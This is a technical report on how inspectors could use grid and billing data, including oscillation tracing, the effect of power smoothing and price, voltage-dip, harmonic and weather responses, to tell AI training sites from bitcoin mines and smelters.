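Utilities can often trace a swing to its source if they have enough recorders nearby. Mishra and colleagues first found the swing's frequency and compared its real and reactive power. The 0.4 Hz signal was mostly real power, so they compared its size and timing on each line in the area. They repeated this at 0.8 and 1.2 Hz, because a second source would be unlikely to match at all three frequencies.

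The strongest signals were at the data centre's supply and on the line that fed the area. A swing on the line could be a cause or an effect, so investigators measured how closely, and with what delay, the voltage followed changes in power at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz. The result pointed to the data centre as the source. A day-long record also showed that the line outage had sent more of the swing down one line but had not started the cycle.

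In the 14.7 Hz case, Mishra and colleagues traced the oscillation by following reactive power instead. One of the three substations in the data-centre area had no recorder, but about as much of the oscillation flowed into it as out of it, so they ruled that substation out and treated the other two as the likely sources. The utility needed the owner's help to find the faulty type of equipment.

Other methods calculate the direction in which an oscillation's energy flows, according to studies cited by Krajacic and colleagues. All of them can identify a place on the grid, but they can't identify the type of computing there. They could lead inspectors from an unexplained 0.7 Hz signal to an undeclared site. They would add little at a declared mine, because inspectors already know its address and the best place to measure is its own electricity supply.

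### Looking for campuses that share a job

A company could also divide one training run among several campuses so that no single site appears to exceed a limit. If the campuses exchange results at the same time, their loads may still rise and fall together. Chaudhary and colleagues tried to detect this pattern in their SCADA study with a measure called the Synchronization Index.

The method takes 30 seconds of power readings from each of N substations, removes slow trends and calculates how closely each pair of loads moves together. It then measures how much of the total variation one shared pattern can explain. In mathematical terms, the index is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, which must not be negative, this simplifies to

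(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For three sites, the index is 0.33 when their loads are unrelated, 0.67 when ρ is 0.5, and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. The same calculation gives each site's share of the common pattern, which was 39%, 52% and 9% in the strongest episode in the test.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on a real-time simulation of a standard 39-bus grid (a bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect). They attached three synthetic AI sites of 200 to 250 MW each and ran the simulation for 800 seconds. The sites' cooling equipment shared a 20-second cycle, so the index was already about 0.52 in normal periods.

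The software raises an alarm when a running total passes 1. Each second, it adds the index minus 0.566, which is the normal level plus a small allowance, and resets the total to zero if it would become negative. At the highest index in the test, 0.773, the total would take five readings to pass 1 from zero. The reported average delay was only 1.8 seconds, so the total had probably already risen before many of the episodes began.

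The alarm detected 52% of the 102 readings that counted as synchronised and raised false alarms on 20.8% of the other 668. About 53 alarms were correct and 139 were false, so only 28% of alarms were correct. It detected five of 13 separate episodes, and the eight it missed lasted three to eight seconds.

Even these figures may overstate how well the method works. Chaudhary and colleagues counted a reading as synchronised if any two sites had a correlation above 0.6, using the same 30 seconds of data as the index. The test therefore mainly shows how well two summaries of the same correlations agree, and says less about how well the index recognises a shared job. The simulated sites also repeated their cycle only 0.3 times a second. One-second readings can follow a cycle that slow, but not one that repeats once a second.

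Loads can also move together for other reasons. Texas mines responding to the same price signal could raise the index as they ramp down, and so could smelters following the same regulation command. The idea would probably work better with PMU data and longer records. If the power of a site declared as a mine kept the same drifting cadence as a known AI campus for several days, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

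### Where the utility's view ends

On-site generation can hide much of a site's demand from the utility, as at the Warrick smelter. If a data centre has its own gas turbines, some of the fast swings in its demand may still reach the grid, because the turbines' controls take time to respond. A site that never connects to the grid would fall outside NERC's draft registration criteria, so inspectors would have to look for its generators, their fuel supply or their heat.

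The hardest case is when the government being inspected also runs the grid. It could withhold the connection file, describe an AI site as a cryptocurrency mine, or invent readings. Rules like those in the United States would not help, because the people enforcing them would answer to the same government.

Readings are easier to fake for one meter than for a whole network. The power flowing into a substation must equal the power flowing out plus losses, so a false record for one customer has to agree with the records of every connected line. If a power swing were removed from the site's data but not from the records of the line feeding it, the mismatch would expose the change. Where a grid crosses a border, the neighbouring operator's recordings can also be used to check the total flow, though they probably wouldn't show a one-second rhythm from a site deep inside the country. A government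 that controlled all the recorders around a site could still alter their records to match, so inspectors would need at least one sealed instrument of their own on the site's supply.

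## Does power smoothing erase the signature of training?

Power smoothing is any software or hardware that reduces swings in a site's demand before they reach the grid. Operators of AI data centres use it mainly because large swings can damage generators, and grid operators have begun to limit these swings. It also protects the site's own equipment. Gan and Ranganathan (2025), in *Balance of power*, describe swings of tens of megawatts at Google that could repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. Such swings wear out transformers and cables, and can trigger backup power supplies when nothing has failed. In Google's test, the chips' temperature also rose and fell by about 20 °C, which can warp their parts over time.

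Smoothing also shrinks the spectral line that an inspector would look for. Some methods make the chips burn extra power during the dips, so their draw is steadier. Others store energy during the dips and release it during the peaks, which steadies the load on the grid side of the storage but not on the chip side.

### Extra computation during the dips

The quickest remedy to deploy is filler computation, which keeps the chips busy while they wait for the gradient exchange. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that runs matrix multiplications on a chip whenever its activity drops and discards the results. Firefly could raise a chip's power draw to its full rated level, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But it had to check each chip's activity every millisecond, which used a considerable amount of the servers' ordinary processing capacity. A fault in the filler could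 also crash the training program.

Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another way to tell when a chip is idle. A program repeatedly sends the chip a tiny task and times it. The task finishes quickly if the chip is idle but has to wait if it is busy. A batch of 100 tasks takes at most 2.5 milliseconds, and the program needs about two batches to react, so it starts or stops the filler within about 5 milliseconds. In a test on an artificial workload, the chip's power stayed fairly stable, but Oracle gives no figure for the remaining swing.

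Meta has used filler on a very large training cluster. The filler runs all the time and gives way when its own instructions start to take longer, a sign that training needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues considered starting it at each dip in power instead, but that would have required major changes to Meta's AI software, and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger it. The filler draws up to about 800 W per GB200 chip and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that the training pulses were "completely mitigated".

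This is good evidence that software can remove the obvious swings at full scale, but it doesn't include a figure for what remained. If the recording came from Meta's usual rack sensors, their one-second averaging would have hidden a 1 Hz cycle. Meta let each chip draw up to 1,020 W. When only the filler was running, a chip that had been working at that limit would still drop by about 220 W, or 18 MW across 83,000 chips. The actual swing was probably smaller, since chips do not always work at their limit and the exchange itself uses some power.

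Google smooths power use by adjusting the training program itself. Its compiler, which turns a model's code into instructions for Google's own AI chips, finds the points where chips will have to wait for one another and balances the work around them. Gan and Ranganathan report a test in which this cut the power swing by nearly half and the temperature swing to about 10 °C, while average power rose slightly and the program slowed by less than 1%. If a 100 MW job had a 30 MW swing, halving it would leave 15 MW, which a fast facility meter would still record clearly.

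### Power floors and ramp limits in the chip

Nvidia built a similar function into its GB200 chips. The operator sets a power floor, and the chip burns extra power whenever the job would use less. Other settings limit how fast power can rise or fall and how long the chip stays at the floor after its work stops. A cloud company can apply these settings without involving the customer who is training the model.

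Choukse and colleagues tested the function on real chips with an artificial load and a floor at 65% of rated power. To estimate its effect on training, they applied a simulated 90% floor to their recording from H100 servers, which raised energy use by 10.5%. A job that would otherwise average 100 MW would use an extra 92,000 MWh a year, costing about $9.2 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

The floor cannot be set above 90% of the chip's rated power, and the chip can briefly exceed that rating by 10%, so its power draw can still vary by at least 20% of the rating. Choukse and colleagues point out that a 100 MW job could not meet a 10 MW limit on swings with this floor. ERCOT has since proposed a limit of that size.

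The sources disagree about how long the smoothing hardware lasts. Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for Nvidia, write that its expected life is reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years of service, but that its actual endurance depends on use. Oracle says the smoothing built into some newer Nvidia racks lasts one to two years and considers it impractical in the long term. Neither publishes wear measurements. A counter in the GB200 tracks how much of this life the operator has used.

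### How much energy a store has to hold

Storage avoids most of the wasted energy. Suppose a load is high for a share ρ of each cycle and lower by ΔP for the rest, and the cycle lasts T seconds. To keep the grid supply at the average, the store must provide (1 − ρ)ΔP during the high phase, which lasts ρT seconds. It therefore needs to hold

ρ(1 − ρ) × ΔP × T.

For the 100,000-chip job in the earlier example, with a 40 MW swing at 1 Hz and chips computing for 70% of each cycle, this comes to 0.7 × 0.3 × 40 MW × 1 s = 8.4 megajoules, or about 2.3 kWh. An electric oven uses roughly that much in an hour.

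Long pauses need far more storage, so they cost much more to smooth than fast swings. If a checkpoint cuts the load by 80 MW for one minute, the storage has to absorb 80 MW × 60 s, or about 1,300 kWh, to keep the grid supply constant. That is more than 500 times as much as for the 0.3-second dip, because the storage has to absorb 80 MW instead of 28 MW (70% of the 40 MW swing), and for 200 times as long. Choukse and colleagues conclude that storage large enough for the start and end of a job would rarely be worth its cost and space, and suggest using the chips' ramp limits for those instead.

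For fast swings, a battery's power rating matters more than its capacity. In the 40 MW example, the battery discharges at 12 MW for 0.7 seconds and charges at 28 MW for 0.3 seconds. Tesla's *Megapack at Data Centers* (2025) lists a battery unit that holds 4 MWh but delivers only 2 MW. If each unit also charges at 2 MW, the site needs 14 of them to absorb 28 MW. Together they hold 56 MWh, about 24,000 times the energy the swing requires.

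Repeated charging and discharging can also age batteries faster, as *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* warns. A 1 Hz cycle repeats 86,400 times a day. At 2.3 kWh per cycle, about 200 MWh passes into and out of the batteries each day, or 3.6 times their total capacity.

But very shallow cycles do less damage than full ones. Jensen and colleagues modelled the ageing of the battery in their own smoothing device, which uses less than 1% of its capacity in normal operation. They predict it would last about 60 years on a recorded H100 trace and about ten years on a trace with deeper and more frequent swings. The 14 Tesla units would be used slightly more heavily for their size than the battery in the ten-year case. Nobody has run such a battery long enough to test these predictions.

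Supercapacitors, which store charge in an electric field instead of through a chemical reaction, suit the fastest swings better. According to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), they can charge and discharge extremely often with little wear, but hold too little energy to smooth swings that last minutes.

### Storage in the rack

Nvidia puts capacitors in the power supplies of its GB300 racks, where they take up about half the space. *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* gives their capacity as 65 joules per chip. In a test on one power shelf during language model training, they cut peak demand on the grid side by 30% and removed most of the rapid variation. The rack handles slower changes with a power cap at the start of a job and a "power burner" mode in the chips at the end.

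By the storage formula, a chip whose power swings by 400 W once a second, with a compute share of 0.7, needs 84 joules to flatten the cycle, so the GB300's 65 joules would not quite be enough. NVIDIA gives a figure of 400 joules per chip for the newer Vera Rubin racks. If all of that energy is usable, it could flatten the same swing for cycles of up to about 4.8 seconds, and many training iterations are no longer than that. The chips in these racks also monitor how full the capacitors are and adjust their power to match.

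Jensen and colleagues at Stanford designed their device, EasyRider, to work with any make of chip. It sits between the rack and its supply. Coils and capacitors filter out changes faster than about 4 Hz, and a battery deals with slower ones. Electronic circuits control the battery directly, so it can respond before software detects a change.

They built a 10 kW prototype and tested it on the power trace from Choukse and colleagues and on one of their own, recorded while two old Nvidia graphics cards trained a small language model. The rack's power could drop by 80% almost at once, but grid-side power never changed by more than 10% of the rack's rating per second. EasyRider also used 19% less energy than a filler program on the small training job. Part of that saving came from avoiding the filler's 41-second warm-up, which would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks. The parts cost about $3,500,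 or $0.35 per watt, so equipping 100 MW of racks at that price would cost $35 million.

The device's control equation shows how much of a swing should get through. If β is the ramp limit as a share of rated power per second, the battery lets through a fraction

β / √(β² + (2πf)²)

of a swing at frequency f. With β = 0.1, as in the prototype, 1.6% of a 1 Hz swing remains, 8% of a 0.2 Hz swing, and 33% of the cycle at 0.045 Hz that Jensen and colleagues found in their test trace. The 16.5 MW spectral line of the 100 MW job in the earlier example would shrink to about 0.26 MW.

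EasyRider limits how fast demand changes but not the size of the change. It spreads a drop over about 30 seconds, after which the load settles at its new level. The facility meter would therefore still show nearly the full drop during a one-minute pause in training. The same is true when a job ends.

### Batteries for a whole site

A site battery smooths the combined load of all the racks near the point where the site connects to the grid. xAI's Memphis site is the best-known example. Tesla's slides quote Elon Musk, xAI's founder, describing shifts of 10 to 20 MW several times a second there in 2024. Tesla North's *xAI Taps $375M in Tesla Megapacks to Power Colossus II* (2025) reports that xAI planned to install more than $375 million of Tesla batteries at its next Memphis data centre. A spokesperson for the energy company Williams told Fortune (2026) that at sites with their own gas generators,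 batteries smooth load swings and also reduce how often the generators have to start and ramp.

The research firm E Source cites a response time of 30 milliseconds for the batteries that Tesla proposes for data centres, compared with 10 milliseconds for a UPS. If a battery copied each swing perfectly but τ seconds late, a fraction 2 sin(πfτ) of a swing at frequency f would remain. For a 30-millisecond delay, that is 4% at 0.2 Hz and 19% at 1 Hz. At 5 Hz it is 91%, so the battery would barely reduce the faster ripple within an iteration. A controller that predicts the cycle could do better, but *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) calls high-performance smoothing with site batteries an open challenge.

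*Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) proposes a controller that splits the load by time scale between a battery and a supercapacitor. The controller is also designed to suppress power swings at the grid's natural frequencies, where they do the most harm.

### The methods compared

The last two rows are based on the calculations above, and the GB200 row is based on hardware limits and a simulation. The other rows come from tests on real chips.

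| Method | Response time | Main cost | Swing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly filler | Checks each chip every millisecond | Under 5% slower, extra energy | No figure, though it can hold a chip at full rated power |
| Meta's filler | Always running | Under 3% slower, extra energy | No visible training pulses, but no figure |
| Google's compiler | Built into the training program | Under 1% slower, slightly more energy | About half |
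| GB200 power floor | Fast, in hardware | 10.5% more energy | At least 20% of the chip's rated power |
| GB300 capacitors | Fast, in hardware | Half the space in the power supply | Peak 30% lower, rapid variation mostly gone |
| EasyRider | Fast, in hardware | About $0.35 per watt | 1.6% at 1 Hz, 33% at 0.045 Hz |
| Site battery | About 30 milliseconds | Purchase and wear | 19% at 1 Hz |

Choukse and colleagues rated three of these approaches. Software can meet the tightest grid limits, but they rated its reliability only medium, and it depends heavily on the cooperation of whoever is training the model. The chip's power floor is cheap and reliable but cannot meet the tightest limits. Rack storage scored well on everything except cost. They recommend combining rack storage for the repeated power swings with controls on the chips for starts, stops and times when the storage is full or empty.

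### How common smoothing is in 2026

No public register shows how many sites use smoothing, but the largest AI companies have adopted it. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says its Fairwater data centres were designed with filler workloads, power thresholds on the chips and on-site storage. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists one of them as operational in July, with an estimated 636 MW of computing equipment. Meta and Oracle have written their own filler software, and Google has applied its compiler method to realistic training jobs.

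Smoothing is also becoming standard in the hardware. Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks were in full production and due to ship in the second half of 2026. An operator who buys them gets the capacitors whether or not the local grid requires smoothing. Smoothing may take longer to reach other sites. When Nvidia announced the GB300 power supply, Santiago Grijalva, an engineering professor at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that it was limited to the company's high-end systems. A site full of older H100s would need filler software or separate storage to smooth its load.

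Operators also have a commercial reason to smooth their load more than the grid requires. They have to size a site's wiring and grid connection for its peak demand, so if storage lowers the peak, the same connection can supply more racks.

### What a flat profile no longer shows

A flat load profile used to be good evidence, though not proof, that a site wasn't training AI models. Now that smoothing is common, a site that trains large models may draw power as steadily from second to second as a bitcoin mine or a smelter. Smoothing equipment at an AI data centre is not evidence that the owner is hiding anything.

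Kimpson and colleagues did not test the detector described earlier against broad smoothing such as EasyRider's, so their results do not show how much of the signature would survive it.

EasyRider might leave a 0.26 MW line from a 100 MW job, about as large as the regular fan or pump cycle that, by the earlier estimate, could set off the detector at a steady mine. So an accurate meter might, in principle, still detect it, but uneven iterations would blur it and other equipment on the same meter could easily mask it. The swing left by a Google-style reduction by half, or the 20% range that GB200 floors can leave, would be much easier to detect.

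Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a declared mine is training AI, and the detector raises no alarm. If it catches 96% of training runs and has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.04) / (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.4%.

If smoothing cuts the detection rate to 50%, the chance falls only to 5.3%. At a detection rate of 5%, it stays at 9.6%, so the inspector learns almost nothing from the quiet record. An alarm would still be worth following up, because smoothing does not make a genuine cryptocurrency mine's load more rhythmic.

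### Measuring behind the store

Storage smooths the power a site draws from the grid, but the swing remains in the wiring between the storage and the chips. At a site with one large battery, an inspector could record the full training cycle with a meter between the battery and the computer halls. A meter on the battery's own connection would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the chips. If a 100 MW job had a 16.5 MW spectral line at 1 Hz, a battery that flattened the load completely would have a line of the same height in its own power.

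Energy storage in the racks makes this harder. Nvidia designed its racks to tolerate power swings internally and remove them only from the power drawn from the grid. The inspector's sensor therefore has to go on the direct-current side of the rack's power supplies, after the capacitors. Meta's site has 83,000 chips at 36 per rack, which makes about 2,300 racks.

The inspector could measure a random sample of the racks. If a training run uses a share s of the racks, the chance that a sample of n racks misses it is (1 − s)ⁿ. For a run on a quarter of the racks, a sample of ten would miss it 5.6% of the time and a sample of twenty 0.3% of the time. The inspector has to choose the sample, and the operator must not be able to move the job to other racks after learning which ones have sensors.

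Measuring several racks at once gives a further check. The power draw of racks running inference for different users should vary independently, so if the draw of racks in separate halls rises and falls together for hours, they are probably working on the same job.

The operator's own records could also help. Choukse and colleagues recommend that sites continuously check their power for frequencies that might harm the grid, and those readings would show the cycle if the sensors were on the load side of the energy storage. Battery logs are less useful. EasyRider's software reads the battery's charge every five seconds, which is frequent enough to follow a 22-second cycle but not a 1 Hz one. The operator controls all these records, so an inspector could use them to support a separate measurement but not to replace it.

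**Filler computation and power floors.** A meter behind the energy store doesn't help when the chips themselves draw steady power, because there is no hidden swing to record. Oracle's filler takes about 5 milliseconds to react, so it could leave a brief notch in the power at the start of each dip. A sensor on one rack would need to take at least several hundred readings a second to show the notch, and small timing differences between chips would blur it. No one appears to have tested whether such traces identify training. The single-chip current probes described earlier record much faster changes and might do better, but the published tests did not include Meta's or Oracle's filler.

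All these measurements require access to the site. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a meter around an input cable, which an inspector could do at an existing data centre without relying on the operator's hardware. But the operator would have to let the inspector in, and might object that the timing of its training runs is a trade secret.

Measurements behind the energy store matter much more at a declared AI data centre than at a declared bitcoin mine. Training and inference can run on the same racks, so inspecting the machines is not enough to tell which is happening. At a mine, an inspector with enough access to install a sensor could usually tell what the site is doing by looking at the machines, so the sensor would be most useful between visits.

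## If the fast swings are gone, what else separates the three?

Smoothing removes swings that last for seconds, but it doesn't change what the machines cost, how they restart after a fault or how much cooling they need. Differences in these show up over minutes to years, so an inspector can look for some of them in ordinary billing records.

| Difference | Are billing readings enough? |
|---|---|
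| Response to electricity prices | Yes, with hourly readings, local prices and the site's supply contract |
| Recovery after a voltage dip | Only for long outages |
| Harmonics | No |
| Power factor | Yes, if the utility also bills for reactive power |
| Dependence on weather | Yes, with temperature records |
| Commissioning and upgrades | Yes |

### What an idle hour costs

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that an AI data centre's computing hardware costs $30 billion per gigawatt of server power, or $30 million per megawatt. Spread over five years (43,800 hours), that is about $685 per megawatt per hour, whether or not the chips are working. Foxconn, which builds AI servers, gives somewhat higher costs. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the company expects electricity for a 1 GW site to cost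 $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation to be about six times that. At full power all year, that comes to $148 per MWh for electricity and $890 for hardware.

Mining machines are far cheaper. The website Live in the Future estimates that one megawatt can power about 286 of them, costing $5,000 to $7,000 each, or $1.4 to $2.0 million in total. Spread over the same five years, that is $33 to $46 per megawatt-hour.

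The owner has already paid for the hardware, so the decision to stop depends on whether an hour's work earns more than its electricity costs. To cover both hardware and electricity over its life, an AI site has to earn about $735 per MWh using Epoch AI's hardware cost and electricity at $50 per MWh, or about $1,040 per MWh using Foxconn's figures.

| | AI site | Bitcoin mine |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware per MW | $30 million | $1.4 to $2.0 million |
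| Hardware cost per MW for each hour | $685 | $33 to $46 |
| Electricity price at which it should stop | About $735 to $1,040 per MWh, if it breaks even | $34 to $59 per MWh at revenue on 6 December |

Other estimates for AI vary widely. Royal's *The Compute Heat Rate* puts the highest electricity price at which AI computing is still worth running at about $3,270 per MWh, averaged over different kinds of work. *The Good Citizen Paradox*, from The Compute Heat Rate, gives an average of $6,350, but only about $250 for the cheapest inference. All these figures are well above the mine's shutdown price. The test is therefore clearest when electricity costs between about $60 and $250 per MWh, because a mine that pays the market price should then be off while nearly every AI site should still be running.

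### Do real mines follow the price?

Texas mines respond to electricity prices, but less strongly when mining earns more. Majumder (2026), in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners*, analysed hourly mining load in three Texas zones in 2021 and 2022. The load stayed near its maximum until the electricity price passed a threshold, which was higher when mining earned more. Above the threshold, a 10% rise in the electricity price cut the load by about 5% when mining revenue was low, about 3% when it was at its median and almost nothing when it was high.

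The mines' load was also about 9% lower during summer daytime hours in 2021 and 39% lower in 2022. It fell as statewide demand approached its monthly peak, even after Majumder accounted for the electricity price. This did not happen on summer nights or in other seasons, so the transmission charge is a likely cause.

Majumder used $150 per PH/s per day as a reference point for mining revenue, nearly eight times the level on 6 December 2026. Today's mines should stop at much lower electricity prices, but the study's percentages may not apply to them. Some evidence comes from November 2025, when older machines earned only about $52 per MWh, close to the average cost of miners' electricity, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*. It concludes that many of these machines very likely switched off, since the network's difficulty fell twice in that period.

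A genuine mine may still run through expensive hours if it has a fixed-price contract and no right to resell the power, because it gains nothing by stopping when the market price rises. The test would not work at all in a country where the state sets one electricity price for the whole year.

An AI company could also imitate a mine's cuts in power use. Switching off 200 MW for 300 hours a year would cost it about $41 million in idle chips (200 MW × 300 hours × $685 per MWh), or 3.4% of its yearly hardware cost. A government determined to hide a training run might accept that loss.

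Batteries could let the chips keep running during a fake cut. To hide 190 MW of demand for four hours, the site would need 760 MWh of storage, or 190 of the 4 MWh Tesla units described earlier. Recharging the batteries over the next 20 hours would add at least 38 MW to the load. An inspector could look for this extra demand after each cut, because a real mine returns to its previous level.

### AI sites that cut their load

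Some AI sites do reduce their demand, which weakens the price test. Emerald AI, which develops software for this purpose, ran a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025 with partners including Nvidia, Oracle and a local utility. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software controlled 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial data centre. It could slow the chips, pause jobs or give a job fewer chips. Each job had a label showing the largest slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours (0, 10, 25 or 50%).

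The utilities asked for a 25% cut lasting three hours, with a 15-minute ramp at each end and no rebound above the earlier level. The software met these requirements on both days when local demand peaked. In a re-enactment of a 2020 emergency in California, it also made a 15% cut and then a further 10% cut. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, no job exceeded its permitted slowdown.

This is good evidence that AI computing can be flexible, but the trial was tiny. At a typical rated power of 400 W each, the 256 chips would draw about 0.1 MW, so a 25% cut would have saved roughly 0.026 MW. The researchers had measured each job's behaviour in advance, and they kept inference running at full speed when it needed immediate answers. They measured power at the chips, so the results don't show what a facility meter would have recorded.

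A later trial in London used fewer but newer chips and was more demanding. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran 96 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, with a total load of 130 kW, for five days. This time the software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish. The grid partners sent 22 requests, some without warning. The cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds in one test, and sustained cuts of 10 to 40% for two to ten hours in others. In the United States, the team also moved 10% of live inference traffic from Virginia to Illinois during a winter peak.

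Much larger sites are following. In *Data centers can be good citizens*, Emerald AI's founder, Sivaram (2026), wrote in September that a flexible AI site of nearly 100 MW would open in Virginia later in the year. Google's contracts with several US utilities allow for a total of 1 GW of demand cuts, though only at certain locations, according to *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026). Google does not disclose the exact terms of these contracts. *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (E&E News) reports that Google cut demand at an Oklahoma data centre during Winter Storm Fern at the local power authority's request.

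The cuts in the trials were much shallower than the 80 to 95% that mines report, and most followed a utility's request instead of the market price. An inspector could compare a site's cuts with the utility's log of requests. A deep cut alone would not prove that a site was a mine, because a company can also save a checkpoint and stop a training run completely.

The price test is therefore better at disproving a declaration than at confirming one. If a supposed mine pays market prices and runs at full load through dozens of hours above its shutdown price, the inspector has good reason to doubt the declaration, but a site that switches off in those hours could still be an AI site. AI sites that reduce their load at such times will probably become more common. Sivaram writes that in June the US energy regulator directed six regional grid operators to accommodate large customers that accept limits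 on their demand in return for faster connections.

A smelter is easier to separate from both, because it rarely follows hourly prices and most potlines cannot stay off for a whole afternoon.

### How each site recovers from a voltage dip

A short circuit on a power line can lower the voltage over a wide area for a fraction of a second. According to Meier and colleagues, manufacturers typically design mining machines and servers to the same industry curve, which sets the depth and length of dip the equipment must tolerate. Cryptocurrency mines and data centres may therefore disconnect during the same dip, but they often reconnect differently.

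A cryptocurrency mine usually has no batteries or generators, because they would add to its costs. If it trips, its demand falls to almost nothing and typically returns to normal within 20 minutes. The mine described earlier, for example, tripped three times because of its cooling drives. Changing the drives' settings solved the problem, so a site's response to one dip may not predict its response to the next.

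Most conventional data centres switch to a UPS, which can power a very large site for one or two minutes and a cloud data centre for about five. If the voltage recovers in that time, the site can return to grid power within seconds. Otherwise its generators start, and they usually have to run for at least 20 to 30 minutes.

A data centre can also stay off the grid long after the voltage has recovered. In July 2024, repeated faults on a line in northern Virginia caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load moved to backup power. NERC's review found that some backup systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, kept their load off the grid until staff reconnected it.

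This test is least reliable for AI training. Meier and colleagues write that training sites often have no UPS for their computers, because training can restart from a checkpoint. Such a site might disconnect and return much as a mine does. Dips deep enough to trip a site are also rare, and inspectors cannot schedule them. Inspectors would need SCADA readings or something faster, because a billing meter with 15-minute intervals cannot reliably distinguish a 20-minute outage from a 30-minute one.

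A smelter should react differently during the dip itself. In the earlier example, half of a cell's 4 volts came from electrical resistance and the other half did not change with the current. If the supply voltage drops by 10% and the rectifier does not adjust, the cell receives 3.6 volts, so its current falls by 20% and its power by 28%. A mining machine's power stays constant unless the dip is deep enough to trip it.

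The smelter's power should recover quickly once the voltage does. This comes from a circuit calculation, not a recording from a smelter. A rectifier with fast controls could hold the current closer to normal during the dip. A deep dip might also trip the rectifiers, and the operator would then have at most a few hours to restore power before the cells began to freeze.

### Sudden drops without a local dip

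AI training can also lose load when nothing is wrong with the grid. Meier and colleagues write that one failed machine can cut 30 to 50% of the active load, and that such failures can happen tens of times a day. By contrast, one failed mining machine removes about 3.5 kW. The drops in AI training load may remain visible after smoothing, unless filler computation hides them.

If the load at a site declared as a cryptocurrency mine repeatedly fell by a third, the inspector could check whether the drops coincided with electricity price spikes, grid faults or failures at its mining pool. Frequent drops that matched none of these would be strong evidence against the declaration. Fifteen-minute billing readings would show the longer drops, but not how suddenly they began.

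Training runs that span several campuses offer another clue. If a voltage dip disconnects one campus, the others may have to pause because they cannot continue without its results. Suppose a fault disconnects an AI campus, and seconds later a declared mine hundreds of kilometres away drops its load even though its own voltage is normal. A single case would prove little, but two or three would strongly suggest that the sites share a job. The inspector would need time-stamped readings from both sites.

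### Harmonics and power factor

The shape of the current can give clues about a site's electrical equipment. Total harmonic distortion (THD) measures how far the current departs from a smooth wave at the mains frequency. If I₁ is the size of that wave and I₂, I₃ and so on are the sizes of the waves at two, three and more times its frequency, then

THD = √(I₂² + I₃² + …) / I₁.

Meier and colleagues cite measurements of 9.24% current distortion and 4.3% voltage distortion at a large Texas cryptocurrency mine. Laboratory tests of an older mining machine, the Antminer S9, showed distortion at the third harmonic and its multiples.

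The site's transformers can keep much of this distortion off the grid. The three phases of the supply are a third of a cycle apart, so their third harmonics are a whole cycle apart and rise and fall together. If the transformer has a delta winding (one connected in a triangle), these harmonics circulate inside it instead of reaching the grid. For example, if the third harmonic made up 8% of the mains current at the Texas mine and the transformer trapped all of it, the remaining distortion would be √(9.24² − 8²), or about 4.6%. Filters could reduce it further.

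Designers of server power supplies usually aim to keep current distortion below about 5% near full load. This target is close to the example mine's 4.6%, although it isn't a measurement from an AI site. THD at the grid connection is therefore unlikely to distinguish a mine from an AI data centre.

Smelter rectifiers have a more distinctive harmonic pattern. In an ideal rectifier, the harmonic current at h times the mains frequency is 1/h as large as the current at the mains frequency. A single 12-pulse unit has an 11th harmonic of 9.1% and a 13th of 7.7%. Smelters often run several units in parallel, with transformers that shift their timing so that these harmonics cancel. With four equal units, the 11th and 13th can cancel completely. If one of the four is out for maintenance, the other three leave an 11th harmonic of about 3%.

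This difference in harmonics may not last. Meier and colleagues describe an Nvidia proposal to convert a data centre's 13,800-volt supply to 800-volt direct current where it enters the site, using rectifiers or electronic transformers. An AI site with a few large rectifiers could have harmonics closer to a smelter's than to those of today's data centres.

Power factor is even less useful for telling a mine from an AI site, because mining machines and AI servers both have power factors close to 1. Either site may also add capacitors that change the power factor measured at the meter. A smelter's rectifiers may draw more reactive power, but its filters can supply much of it on site.

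Harmonics are more useful for detecting changes at a site whose equipment inspectors have already seen. If a mine's harmonics changed sharply while its load, transformers and filters stayed the same, the owner might have replaced the machines. A power-quality meter can record the change, but inspectors should also check whether a new neighbour on the same line has changed the supply voltage.

### Hot days and cold nights

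Weather changes a site's demand mainly through cooling. Engineers measure the extra load with power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use. Some miners in the ESIG survey reported 4% overhead, which is a PUE of 1.04, compared with an industry average of 1.56 for data centres and 1.09 at Google's sites.

At a mine that draws 200 MW with a PUE of 1.04, everything except the mining machines uses about 7.7 MW. At a data centre that draws the same power, everything except the computing equipment uses about 16.5 MW with a PUE of 1.09 and 72 MW with a PUE of 1.56. If a supposed mine's demand rose by 20 MW between a cold week and a hot one, cooling could not explain the rise if the site were an efficient mine. Before doubting that the site was a mine, an inspector would have to rule out that it had added machines or changed its mining in response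 to electricity prices.

A small seasonal change in demand is much weaker evidence. An efficient AI data centre may need little more cooling power than a mine, and a site at the limit of its grid connection could slow its chips on hot days to leave enough power for cooling. A potline needs no chilled air, so a smelter's demand should barely change with the weather.

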